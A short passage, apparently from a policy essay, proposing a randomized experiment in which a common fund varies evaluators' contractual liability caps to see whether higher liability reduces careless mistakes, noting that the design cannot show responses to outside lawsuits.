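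A common fund could test liability more directly than any of this. It could assign evaluators at random, pay them all the same fee and repeat the same share of each evaluator's tests, but vary the liability cap in their contracts. Half the evaluators might be liable for no more than their fee if they were careless, and the other half for up to $5 million, with the fund paying for equivalent insurance. If the second group made fewer mistakes without giving more false warnings or turning down more work, the higher cap would be the likely reason. The experiment would cover only what an evaluator owes the fund under its contract, so it could not show how evaluators would respond to lawsuits from people outside the contract.
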